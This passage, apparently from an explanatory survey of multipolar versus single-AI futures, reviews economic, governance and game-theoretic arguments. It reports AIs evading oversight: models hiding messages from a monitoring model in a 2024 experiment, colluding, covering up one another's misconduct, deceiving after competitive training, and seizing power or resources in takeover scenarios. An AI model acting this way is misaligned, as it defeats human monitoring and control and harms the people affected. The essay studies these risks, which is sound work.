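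Because humans would be weak, AIs would gain little by seizing their wealth, but may also be able to defeat them without destroying much. If the attack destroyed only 1% of all wealth, the AIs would end up with 99% and would gain by attacking. Humans would then need some other protection. AIs might defend human property because their own depends on the same laws, and because an AI that robbed humans might rob other AIs next.

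Critics reply that laws have not always restrained people strong enough to ignore them. The Roman general Sulla marched his army on Rome in 88 BC, and Napoleon seized power in France in 1799. Both had risen under the institutions they overturned. Critics add that an AI too weak to rule the world might still be able to destroy it, if attack is much easier than defence.

The usual answer is that AIs will get better at coordinating only gradually, so people will notice power concentrating and have time to respond, and later dangers can be left to smarter successors. This is mainly a forecast for the coming decades, so it is compatible with Bostrom's view that a singleton will probably form eventually. It also depends on people still being able to stop the trend once they notice it.

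### Services instead of rulers

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a world of *comprehensive AI services*, in which many systems each perform limited tasks, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft part. The services are comprehensive because they include developing new services, so AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Agents are among the products of that research, but Drexler doubts that very capable AI has to take the form of agents with lasting goals of their own.

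In cancer research, for example, Drexler expects separate systems to propose experiments, model cells, manage projects and criticise one another's plans, while doctors, patients and regulators keep their present roles. None of these systems would need a general goal of ridding the world of cancer. By contrast, writers on AI risk have imagined a single superintelligent agent that, when told to cure cancer, steals resources, builds robotic laboratories at nature's expense or kidnaps people to experiment on.

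His account of learning also challenges the argument from local agents. A thousand self-driving cars can send their experience to one developer, which trains an improved driving model, tests it and sends it back to every car. The fleet gathers experience a thousand times faster than one car, and each car bears a thousandth of the training cost. If port agents learned this way, they could act independently without each learning separately. A port would still have to cope with a new kind of attack until the next update arrived, but most of the agents' learning could happen under central supervision.

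Drexler expects people to keep control of strategy. Speed matters when a system has to intercept a missile or trade shares, but governments revise their strategies over years. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to plan but still allows a very fast response. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader can choose among them without losing much time. The leader would have little control if every option came from systems the leader could not check. Drexler would have competing systems propose plans and look for faults in one another's.

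Services own nothing, and the money they make goes to their owners, who might be many or very few. Drexler thinks automated research is compatible with either, and that proprietary tools could let a leading developer pull far ahead. A single company or government could therefore still rule a world of obedient services. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists economic concentration among the questions he leaves underexplored.

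Drexler assumes that services would leave people with little practical reason to build agents with open-ended goals. An obvious objection is that many people would like an agent they could tell to make as much money as possible. Drexler acknowledges that people may build such money-maximisers, and that these agents would pose particularly difficult problems. He hopes that powerful security services would already exist by then.

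In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his model fitted reality "quite well", although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. His more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and points to the spread of systems built from many components. Today's AI fits this only in part. Companies divide work among agents with limited roles, but those agents often run on one very general model, which could just as easily pursue a broad goal if given one.

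### General ability from many narrower agents

A group of limited agents might be able to do what none of them can do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this possibility *patchwork AGI*. In the paper's example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines the results. Common communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another.

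The economic case for a patchwork is that the strongest model costs too much for most jobs. Businesses will often choose something cheaper that is good enough, so many specialised agents can find customers. General intelligence would then be "a state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which humans mainly direct and check the work. Agents might also give humans narrow jobs, such as physical tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a weaker kind of patchwork AGI if the agents set the objectives.

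This could develop slowly as agents gained skills, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better way to divide up work. People might not notice at first, because there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They also expect the cost of reorganising businesses to slow the process. If connecting agents became almost free, the network could grow faster than the safeguards around it.

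*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) classifies economies in which AI agents would trade by whether someone designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how easily money and information can cross their boundaries. A designed economy with closed boundaries could be a safe place for experiments. At the other extreme, agents take part in the ordinary human economy, which is where things are heading by default. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents make payments and put up deposits, but would register each one to a legal owner, a person or company accountable for what it did.

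In a 2026 article, the sociologist James Evans, the design theorist Benjamin Bratton and the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue more broadly that intelligence has always been plural and social, and that even a single reasoning model works partly by simulating a debate among different points of view. They expect the next great increase in intelligence to look more like the growth of a city, with people and AIs working in many combinations, than the birth of one enormous mind.

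Agents with different tools or data can clearly do more together, as the financial report shows, but copies of one model with the same information add much less because they tend to make the same mistakes. The strongest single models are also improving quickly. Tomašev and colleagues expect a patchwork partly because most models could not manage three-hour software tasks. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, and fewer jobs will need a team. Lower cost may then be a better reason to use many agents than the limits of what one agent can do.

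### Change at the speed of organisations

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because developing new methods, building useful applications and adopting them widely each take a different amount of time. A laboratory might take only months to produce a model that can schedule ships. A software company then has to turn the model into a reliable product, and a port has to change its contracts, staffing and safety rules before it can depend on that product.

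People and organisations stay in control throughout, and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. AIs own nothing, and most people still live on wages. Narayanan sums up the outlook for labour on a slide in *AI as Normal Technology*: "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." This is compatible with great inequality. In the journalist Derek Thompson's account of this view, it is normal for a new technology to create powerful monopolies, as railways and oil did.

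In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. They expect effects that nobody can foresee, and want institutions able to adapt to them. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that slow adoption doesn't hold back attackers in the same way, because they can use AI to do harm without first reorganising a company. The danger from misuse therefore depends on the offence-defence balance and on how well society can withstand attacks.

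The economic evidence so far supports them. Thompson, who disagrees with them about the risks, accepted in 2026 that growth was about average, that American unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But we would expect to see this early on whether adoption will take decades or is about to accelerate. *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a different objection, that a change can arrive slowly and still be unlike anything before it.

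Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where AI's builders are also its users. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for ports, hospitals or regulators. METR estimates that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's own contribution to research, which suggests that this is already happening. AI capabilities could then improve quickly while most of the economy changed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's division of labour is meant for a world with advanced AI but without superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as people usually conceive of it. If they are wrong about that, controlling AI might be much harder than they expect.

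### Where the pictures disagree

| Picture | Who holds power | What AIs earn and own | What humans live on | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied minds | Clans of ems | Wages near the cost of hardware, and shared clan assets | Capital | Emulations arrive before other human-level AI |
| AIs under inherited laws | Many AIs, with humans as weaker owners | Incomes and property | Capital | AIs gain more from trade than from force |
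| AI services | Whoever directs and owns the services | Nothing | Left open | People have little need for open-ended agents |
| Patchwork of agents | Agents' owners and those who set the market rules | Money handled for their owners | Directing and checking agents, and owning them | Many specialists are cheaper than one strong model |
| Normal technology | People and existing organisations | Nothing | Mostly wages | Adoption is slow and people can keep control |

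These worlds could also follow one another. AI might begin as an ordinary product, grow into a network of agents that does most jobs, and later gain the right to own property. Nobody would have to choose the whole sequence, and human influence might shrink gradually.

The most important difference for most people is whether human work keeps its value. If it doesn't, people with no savings can't earn a living and must depend on relatives, charity or the state, however rich humanity becomes. A government could tax the owners of capital and pay everyone an income, but only if it still had the power to collect the tax. Hanson's forecast of great human wealth and the hope that AIs will respect property both leave open how humans would share what they own.

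### Personal agents in 2026

Companies now offer agents that act for individual people. Meta has one called Muse. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, buy things and write messages for their users.

An agent that shops for its user has joined the human economy in the way Tomašev and colleagues expected by default. It spends its user's money and has none of its own, so it is closer to Drexler's services than to Hanson's ems. But handling someone's shopping and messages is a less clearly bounded task than translating a document.

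An individual can start using such an agent without anyone else's permission, so personal agents could spread much faster than AI spreads through organisations. Their fast spread would not be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because people can open an account without trusting the agent with anything important. Before a company handed its purchasing to agents, it would still have to decide who was responsible for their mistakes.

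The number of agents is also a misleading measure of how widely power is spread. If ten million people with different wishes each had a Muse agent, Meta could still change the model or the standing instructions behind all of them. Economics may be the best guide to how the agents affect prices, but game theory is a better guide to the rivalry between Meta, OpenAI and the few other companies that supply them.

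This arrangement resembles the central policy and local agents of a singleton, but on a much smaller scale and with competitors. Each agent has information about its user that the company's staff lack, and acts without waiting for them. The company can still influence many decisions at once, for example by making its agents slightly more likely to buy from shops that pay it a commission. Outsiders could also exploit the agents' uniformity. A seller who found a product description that reliably persuaded one Muse agent might be able to use it to persuade the rest.

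## Would a world of many AIs be safer?

Supporters of a world of many AIs think it reckless to let humanity's future depend on one AI's goals. Opponents reply that many AIs could do harm that a single ruling AI would not, for instance by fighting one another, and that competition might make even well-meaning AIs dangerous.

### One gamble or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that many AIs would be safer. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one of them takes over, humans have a 10% chance of a good outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans have better odds if a large population of AIs survives, because about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Small states often get some of what they want by joining coalitions, and humans might do the same. In a conflict between two evenly matched AIs, a little human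 help could decide which one wins.

How much this improves the odds depends on how many allies humans need. Suppose there are 100 AIs and each independently has a 10% chance of being aligned.

| What humans need | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|
| A single aligned ruler | 10% |
| At least 5 aligned AIs out of 100 | 98% |
| At least 10 out of 100 | 55% |
| At least 20 out of 100 | 0.2% |

Having more AIs makes the outcome more predictable. That is good for humans if they need only 5% of the AIs to be aligned to protect them, but if they need 20%, a single ruler gives them better odds. The calculation also assumes that the AIs turn out well or badly independently, but today's models share many mistakes. If the 100 AIs were either all aligned or all misaligned, humans would have a 10% chance of being protected, however many allies they needed.

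Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main reservation is that humans could die as bystanders in long wars between AIs, even if many of those AIs wished them well. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars were likely enough, taking a one-time risk on a single ruler could be safer.

### Learning from mistakes

A multipolar world also allows second chances. If the first very capable AI has a flaw but cannot take over, its developers can study what went wrong and build a better successor, whereas nobody could replace a singleton that turned out badly. Language models have improved partly in this way. Researchers in 2015 would probably have failed to make GPT-4 behave acceptably at the first attempt, because they had never seen anything like it. Developers found methods that work fairly well by trying them on weaker models first.

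Second chances help only with mistakes that people notice and survive. Developers also need time and money to fix those mistakes, and competition may leave them little of either. In the textbook market described earlier, three equal sellers charge 32.50 for a product that costs 10 to supply. If one of them adds a safety measure that costs 1 per unit, its profit falls by about 7%, but it remains profitable. With a thousand sellers, the price is only about 10.09, so a seller that added the measure would have a cost of 11 and lose money on every unit. If a law made all thousand adopt the measure, the price would rise to about 11.09 and they could all stay in business.

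For safety work, time may be a bigger problem than money. Each new kind of AI may need new safety methods, and a developer that waits for them can lose its customers to one that doesn't. Even a short delay could be expensive because software is so easy to copy. On the other hand, developers may race less desperately if nobody expects a single winner, because one that falls behind in a multipolar world loses some market share rather than everything.

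So far, competition has not driven out careful developers. OpenAI and Anthropic lead on many measures of ability, and they also make the models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Customers want agents that don't delete their colleagues' files, so some safety work pays for itself. But customers have less reason to pay to prevent harm that would fall on strangers or come years later.

### Good AIs as police

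Human societies survive with many criminals in them because most people cooperate against crime. A large majority of well-behaved AIs might contain a few rogue ones in the same way. Whether they could depends on the offence-defence balance. Suppose that rogue AIs control a fraction *r* of the world's resources, and that stopping an attack costs *k* times as much as launching it. The others can hold the rogues off if

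*r* < 1/(1 + *k*).

If attack and defence take equal resources, the rogues need half of all resources to win. If defence takes ten times as much as attack, they need about 9%, and if it takes a thousand times as much, about 0.1%.

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that if technology keeps advancing, we will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless we have much stronger policing and global governance by then. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. His best-known example is a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. If a million independent AIs had such a weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them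 used it that year.

A disaster could also happen without any rogue agents. Two powers might each have weapons that give a great advantage to whoever strikes first, so each has reason to attack before the other does. Or many agents might each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as with pollution.

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true. If it is, that is a reason to prefer a singleton, which could police everyone. Hanson worries that stronger global governance would create a single point of failure and reduce competition between political systems. Supporters of a multipolar world would rather make attacks harder. For example, seL4, a small operating-system core, gives each component access only to what its job requires, so an intruder who breaks into one gains little. Mathematical proofs confirm that seL4 keeps the components apart. Such designs protect well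 against hacking, but they would not stop an engineered disease.

AI police also need to be willing to report one another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that many plans for safe AI, such as having one AI check another's work, assume that the AIs will not secretly cooperate. They describe a 2024 experiment in which one model hid a message for another inside innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored the text. GPT-4 got its messages through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. Success rates rose significantly when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. An overseer from a rival developer might have less reason to collude with the models it monitors, but it might also know less about them and miss more of their messages.

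### What groups of AIs have done so far

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of AIs into three kinds. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together, for example when two ports promise the same grain. *Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. *Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, such as rival sellers keeping prices high.

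Some of the best evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software in 2017 that learns from data. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2020) found that the software raised margins over wholesale prices by 9% at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without any. Where there were only two stations, margins rose by 28% if both used the software and did not change if only one did. The increase took about a year to appear. These results suggest that the programs learned not to undercut each other, although the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software.

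Laboratory studies show how this can happen without any message or agreement. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms compete in a simulated market where they could see only past prices. The algorithms learned to keep prices high and to punish any price cut with a temporary price war. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 also arrived at high prices without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices were.

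AI agents that can collude to keep prices high may also be able to cooperate to maintain peace, so it would be unwise to train AIs never to cooperate. *Institutional AI* (2026), which studies collusion between language models, notes that distinguishing harmful collusion from useful cooperation is still an open problem.

Other experiments found too little cooperation. In a 2024 test called GovSim, groups of agents had to share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. The best of 15 language models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. In Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues' 2024 simulation of eight countries, all five language models escalated conflicts in some way, even though peaceful options were available. Both studies used models that are now old, so their numbers are a poor guide to how today's agents would behave.

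Agents can also cause trouble together without colluding or fighting. In 2011, two Amazon sellers used simple programs to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other seller's, and the other used 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and one reached nearly $24 million. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $20 million after 52 rounds. Either program would have been harmless if the other seller had kept a fixed price.

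Work from 2026 supports the view that testing agents one at a time is not enough. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that such tests cannot predict collusion, information leaks between agents, or errors that spread from one agent to the next. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) warns that individually aligned agents can take part in harmful group behaviour. *EAIR* (2026) describes a study of fifteen such risks, which found that they were not rare and that safeguards on individual agents did not prevent them.

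These findings weaken the hope that a multipolar world will be safe if most of its AIs are aligned. They do less to support a singleton, because a singleton would also consist of many interacting agents. However, it could redesign all of them when something went wrong, whereas independent owners would have to agree on a remedy.

### Losing influence without a coup

Power could stay divided among many AIs, companies and states while humans lost nearly all their share. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI plotting to seize power or any sudden jump in capability.

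Kulveit and colleagues ask why societies serve people at all. They think societies do so more because economies, states and cultures cannot run without human work than because people vote and choose what to buy. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy consists largely of humans producing things for other humans. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gives it reason to educate people and keep most of them reasonably content.

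Suppose AIs could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply than people. Companies that insisted on having people make decisions would lose business to those that didn't, and wages would dwindle. The state would then get most of its revenue from companies run by AIs. Governments that live on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens, because they don't depend on taxing them. A government with an AI army also wouldn't have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but AIs would draft the laws and advise the politicians who passed them.

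Culture could change in a similar way. Ideologies that badly harm their followers have tended to die out when the communities that held them failed. If AIs spread an ideology, it could survive without healthy human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that remedies in one area can cause problems in another. A state that supports people who have lost their wages gains power over them just as it stops needing them, and if it also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. People might end up rich but with little influence over how the world develops. In a worse case, AIs would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

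Paul Christiano described something similar in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He feared that AIs would get better at improving what people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, while people lost the ability to get what they actually wanted. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. Each does its own job well, but together they use up resources that humans need to survive, and if any one of them is stopped, another takes its place.

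People may lose influence in smaller ways first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that humans will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs acting alone. If the mixed teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work may gradually stop reflecting what people care about. In simulations for *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant that helped one user sometimes left a bystander with less influence over what happened next. How often this happened depended heavily on the goal the researchers gave the assistant, and more capable assistants were not always worse.

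Davidson disputes much of the economic argument in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, their pay may fall close to their running costs, as in Hanson's society of ems, and humans could also tax it. He expects this to concentrate wealth among a few people, which is dangerous but leaves some humans in control. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would all lose power while truthful superintelligent advisers warned them of it. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

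Defenders of the argument reply that property is only as safe as the state that protects it, and that someone who cannot earn wages may never recover from losing it. They add that someone can keep formal power but lose real control. For example, British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government spends the money. This is a weak example of power declining quietly, because English kings lost theirs largely through civil war, an execution and the threat of further revolts.

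Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario includes the pressures that would speed up the loss of human influence but leaves out the political opposition that might slow or reverse it. People who saw their livelihoods disappearing would probably organise against it. Jedlička does not find this very reassuring, because he thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict.

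Some people who think gradual disempowerment is likely don't think it would be bad, as 80,000 Hours noted when introducing an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper. European aristocrats lost much of their power after the Industrial Revolution, but most other people benefited and many aristocrats still lived well. The comparison holds only if the new powers treat humans decently and the AIs have lives that matter morally.

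The argument is more convincing for most people than for the AIs' owners. Ordinary workers could lose their wages and bargaining power even if every AI obeyed its owner. The owners would lose control too only if their AIs served them poorly or if competition were so fierce that anyone who slowed down would lose to rivals.

### Selection among AIs

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom contrasted agents that spend some of their resources on what makes life worth living, such as art, play and friendship, with agents that spend everything on competing and multiplying. If competition continued without limits, the second kind could take over. The result might be an enormously productive civilisation in which nobody enjoyed anything or was even conscious. Bostrom argued that only a singleton could reliably prevent this, for example by taxing the agents that did nothing but compete.

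Dan Hendrycks applied a similar argument to AI companies in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in success, and he expects AIs to have all three. Developers build different models, new models inherit much from old ones, and companies make more copies of the models that make money. He fears that companies and armies would end up favouring AIs that deceive people and gather power, because such AIs would often get better results.

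A small advantage can be decisive in the long run. For example, ruthless AIs that begin with 1% of all resources could eventually hold most of them if their share grows 1% more than the rest in every cycle of reinvestment.

| Cycles | Ruthless AIs' share of resources |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 250 | 11% |
| 462 | 50% |
| 924 | 99% |

The ruthless AIs need 462 years to reach half of all resources if each cycle takes a year, 38 years if it takes a month, and about 15 months if it takes a day. People would have plenty of time to respond in the first case and very little in the last.

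Kindness may slow an AI's growth much less than this example assumes. If an AI that could grow by 10% a year gave 1% of its profits to humans, it would still grow by 9.9%. It would take about 760 years to fall to half the size of a rival that started out equal and gave nothing. A patient AI could avoid even this slowdown by reinvesting everything now and being generous later. Cruel AIs with long-term goals would also reinvest everything, so selection for growth would hardly favor one over the other.

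Selection would also be weak if AIs copied themselves almost perfectly. It would be strongest where AIs earned barely enough to cover their running costs, because even a small gift might put a generous AI out of business.

People also influence selection by deciding which models to copy. Breeders made dogs tamer than wolves, and customers might likewise favour honest AIs, though they can only reward what they can see. *EAIR* cites *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), in which Batu El and James Zou found that models trained to compete for audiences won more sales, votes or attention but also became more deceptive. A 6.3% rise in simulated sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing.

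An AI's starting character matters too. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had groups of agents play a cooperation game over several generations, in which new agents learned from the strategies of successful earlier ones. Groups based on a Claude model cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. Groups based on a GPT-4 model began at about 70% and declined, and groups based on a Gemini model often stayed below 60%. So the same kind of selection can preserve cooperation in one population and erode it in another. The experiment covered only three models and one game, and the agents could not change their underlying models, as they might over centuries of real competition.

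### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of a multipolar world should become less confident if careful developers keep losing customers to careless ones, or if AI lowers the cost of attacks faster than it improves defences. They should also become less confident if AIs from different developers often cover up one another's misconduct, because they hope good AIs will police bad ones, and that can work only if the good ones are willing to report misconduct.

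Those who expect competition to end badly should reconsider if several developers stay roughly level for many generations of models while the models become more honest. The evidence would be especially strong if this happened without laws that force every developer to pay for safety. If other AIs contained a series of serious failures and later models did not repeat them, that would be good evidence that second chances work.

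Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could reveal a gradual loss of human influence, such as labour's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AIs make, and how much AIs spend without supervision. A lasting fall in labour's share would be striking after a century of stability, but it would not refute Davidson, who expects wages to disappear and capital to replace them as the source of human income. A better test of the two views would be whether voters and owners could still force through a policy that AI-run companies opposed. Economic growth would be weak evidence either way, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy to look healthy while people lose control of it.

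The choice between one ruling AI and many depends most on whether people can reliably check an AI's goals before giving it power. If they could, choosing a singleton would no longer mean trusting an AI whose goals are unknown, and its ability to prevent wars and races would count for more. The check would also make a multipolar world safer, but every developer would have to use it, whereas a singleton would have to pass only once.

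## How could many AIs and humans coordinate?

The danger of a world with many AIs depends heavily on whether the AIs and humans in it can make and keep agreements. States with capable leaders have fought many ruinous wars, even though clever rivals seem to have strong reasons to reach agreements instead of destroying things they both want. Some of the causes of those wars could also affect AIs.

### Why rational rivals might fight

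In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two rational opponents would fight when a deal would leave both better off. Suppose AIs A and B dispute the output of a power grid, worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.7, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. A can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, and B can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Any split that gives A between 60 and 80 is therefore better than war for both.

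Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*. Its width is the combined cost of fighting, here 20, so some acceptable deal exists whenever war costs anything. The result assumes that neither side likes gambling and that the two sides can divide the prize. Few prizes are indivisible in practice, because one side can pay the other to give way. The sides can also draw lots, and Fearon notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

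The range can vanish if the two sides have different information. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 50% chance, A wants at least 70 and B wants at least 40. That adds up to 110, which is more than the 100 there is to share.

They could compare what they know, but each has reason to bluff. Suppose A knows the odds but not how much a war would hurt B. There is a 70% chance that the harm to B would be 25, in which case B would let A take 95, and a 30% chance that it would be only 10, in which case B would let A take at most 80. Demanding 80 gets A 80 for certain. Demanding 95 gets A 95 if B accepts and 60 if they fight, an average of 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5, so A demands 95 and accepts a 30% risk of war. B could say that war would hurt it little, but it would say this whether or not it was true, so A learns nothing.

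Proving that you have an advantage can also make you lose it. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if his forces attacked immediately. The Japanese could not correct the Russians' mistake by explaining how they planned to win, because that would have helped Russia prepare. Similarly, an AI that had found a flaw in a rival's software could not demonstrate the flaw without prompting the rival to fix it.

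Even if neither side hides anything, a shift in power can make peace impossible. Suppose the grid produces 100 a year for ten years, a war would settle who owns it for all the remaining years, and each side would lose 100 by fighting. A has a 0.7 chance of winning now, so it can expect 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = 600 from a war. But B is growing, and from the second year A's chance will be only 0.3. B will then be able to limit A to what it could expect from a war at that point, which is 0.3 × 900 − 100 = 170. Even if B gives A everything the grid produces in the first year, A ends up with only 270, so it attacks at once.

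Both would do better if B could commit to giving A 65 every year. A would get 650, and B would get 350 instead of the 200 it can expect from war. But nothing would make B keep that promise once it was stronger. As Fearon points out, a declining power like A may start a war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear a future attack.

A large advantage for whoever strikes first causes a similar problem. If A wins the original one-off dispute with probability 0.85 when it attacks first and 0.6 when B does, A wants at least 75 and B at least 30, for a total of at least 105. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation, but not here if the loser doesn't survive to retaliate.

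Robert Powell (2006) traced several such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. AI could produce faster shifts than any state has faced. At the recent pace of progress, a state that stopped advancing would have about a tenth of its rival's capability after a year. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that such shifts create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects both kinds of failure to be especially likely between AIs and humans, partly because AIs' capabilities are hard for people to measure and their workings hard to interpret.

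A rising power can sometimes avoid war by giving away some of its new strength. For example, European states that gained territory used to let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI developer that suddenly pulled ahead could share its model or its chips, though it would give up the lead it had raced to win.

### Programs that read each other

AIs may be able to make promises that human leaders cannot, because one AI might read the code that determines what another will do. The usual test case is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

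In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens when the players submit programs that can read each other. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Such a pair of programs is called a *program equilibrium*.

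This version breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a harmless comment to one of two identical programs makes them defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a sturdier program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof existed that they cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement "they cooperate" would be true. FairBot's proof system can verify this reasoning. Löb's theorem guarantees that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and both FairBots find it, even if their programmers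 used different languages. Tivy cites the limits of self-reference as an obstacle to agreements of this kind, but Löb's theorem, which is about self-reference, makes this one possible.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler program that needs no proofs. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two of these programs interact, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without simulating, after about 20 steps on average. Each earlier simulation then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only 5% of the time.

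These results are hard to apply to ordinary software. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. Institutions that can read each other's rules can also behave unexpectedly. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that some of them will cooperate when one would expect them to defect.

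Language models have made it easier to read a program's code and predict what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' descriptive names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

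Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs and revise them after seeing their opponents' code. Some agents were told to cooperate, some to deceive when it was to their advantage, and some to maximise their score. In a simulation where successful types multiplied, either the cooperators or the deceivers could take over the population in the prisoner's dilemma and stay dominant. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the score-maximisers displaced both. Reading an opponent's program therefore made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

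Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. In his game, one player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all. A language model judged what each of nine strategies would do against every other. The best-performing strategy shared with anyone who would share with it. "Always share" came eighth and "always take" came last. Because extra units were worth less to a player who already had many, receiving one share made up for giving about five.

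Even the conditional cooperators did not always cooperate with each other. One took from anyone who shared with takers, including the player that always shared. Another took from anyone who would take from that player. These two strategies therefore took from each other, although each would have shared with a copy of itself.

In all these games, the players follow the strategies they submit, but a real AI could show its rivals one program and run another, or its owner could change it after the inspection. Today's models also consist of billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from these whether a model will keep a promise. An AI that shared its code with a rival to show its good intentions might also expose its weaknesses.

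The power to make binding commitments can even cause a fight. In the original dispute over the grid, A might bind itself to accept no less than 78 while B binds itself to give no more than 62. Each demand lies within the bargaining range, but they are incompatible, so the result is war. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers separating an AI's basic demands from conditional terms for renegotiating them. If the demands clashed, the AIs could then fall back on a compromise without breaking their commitments.

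### Merging goals

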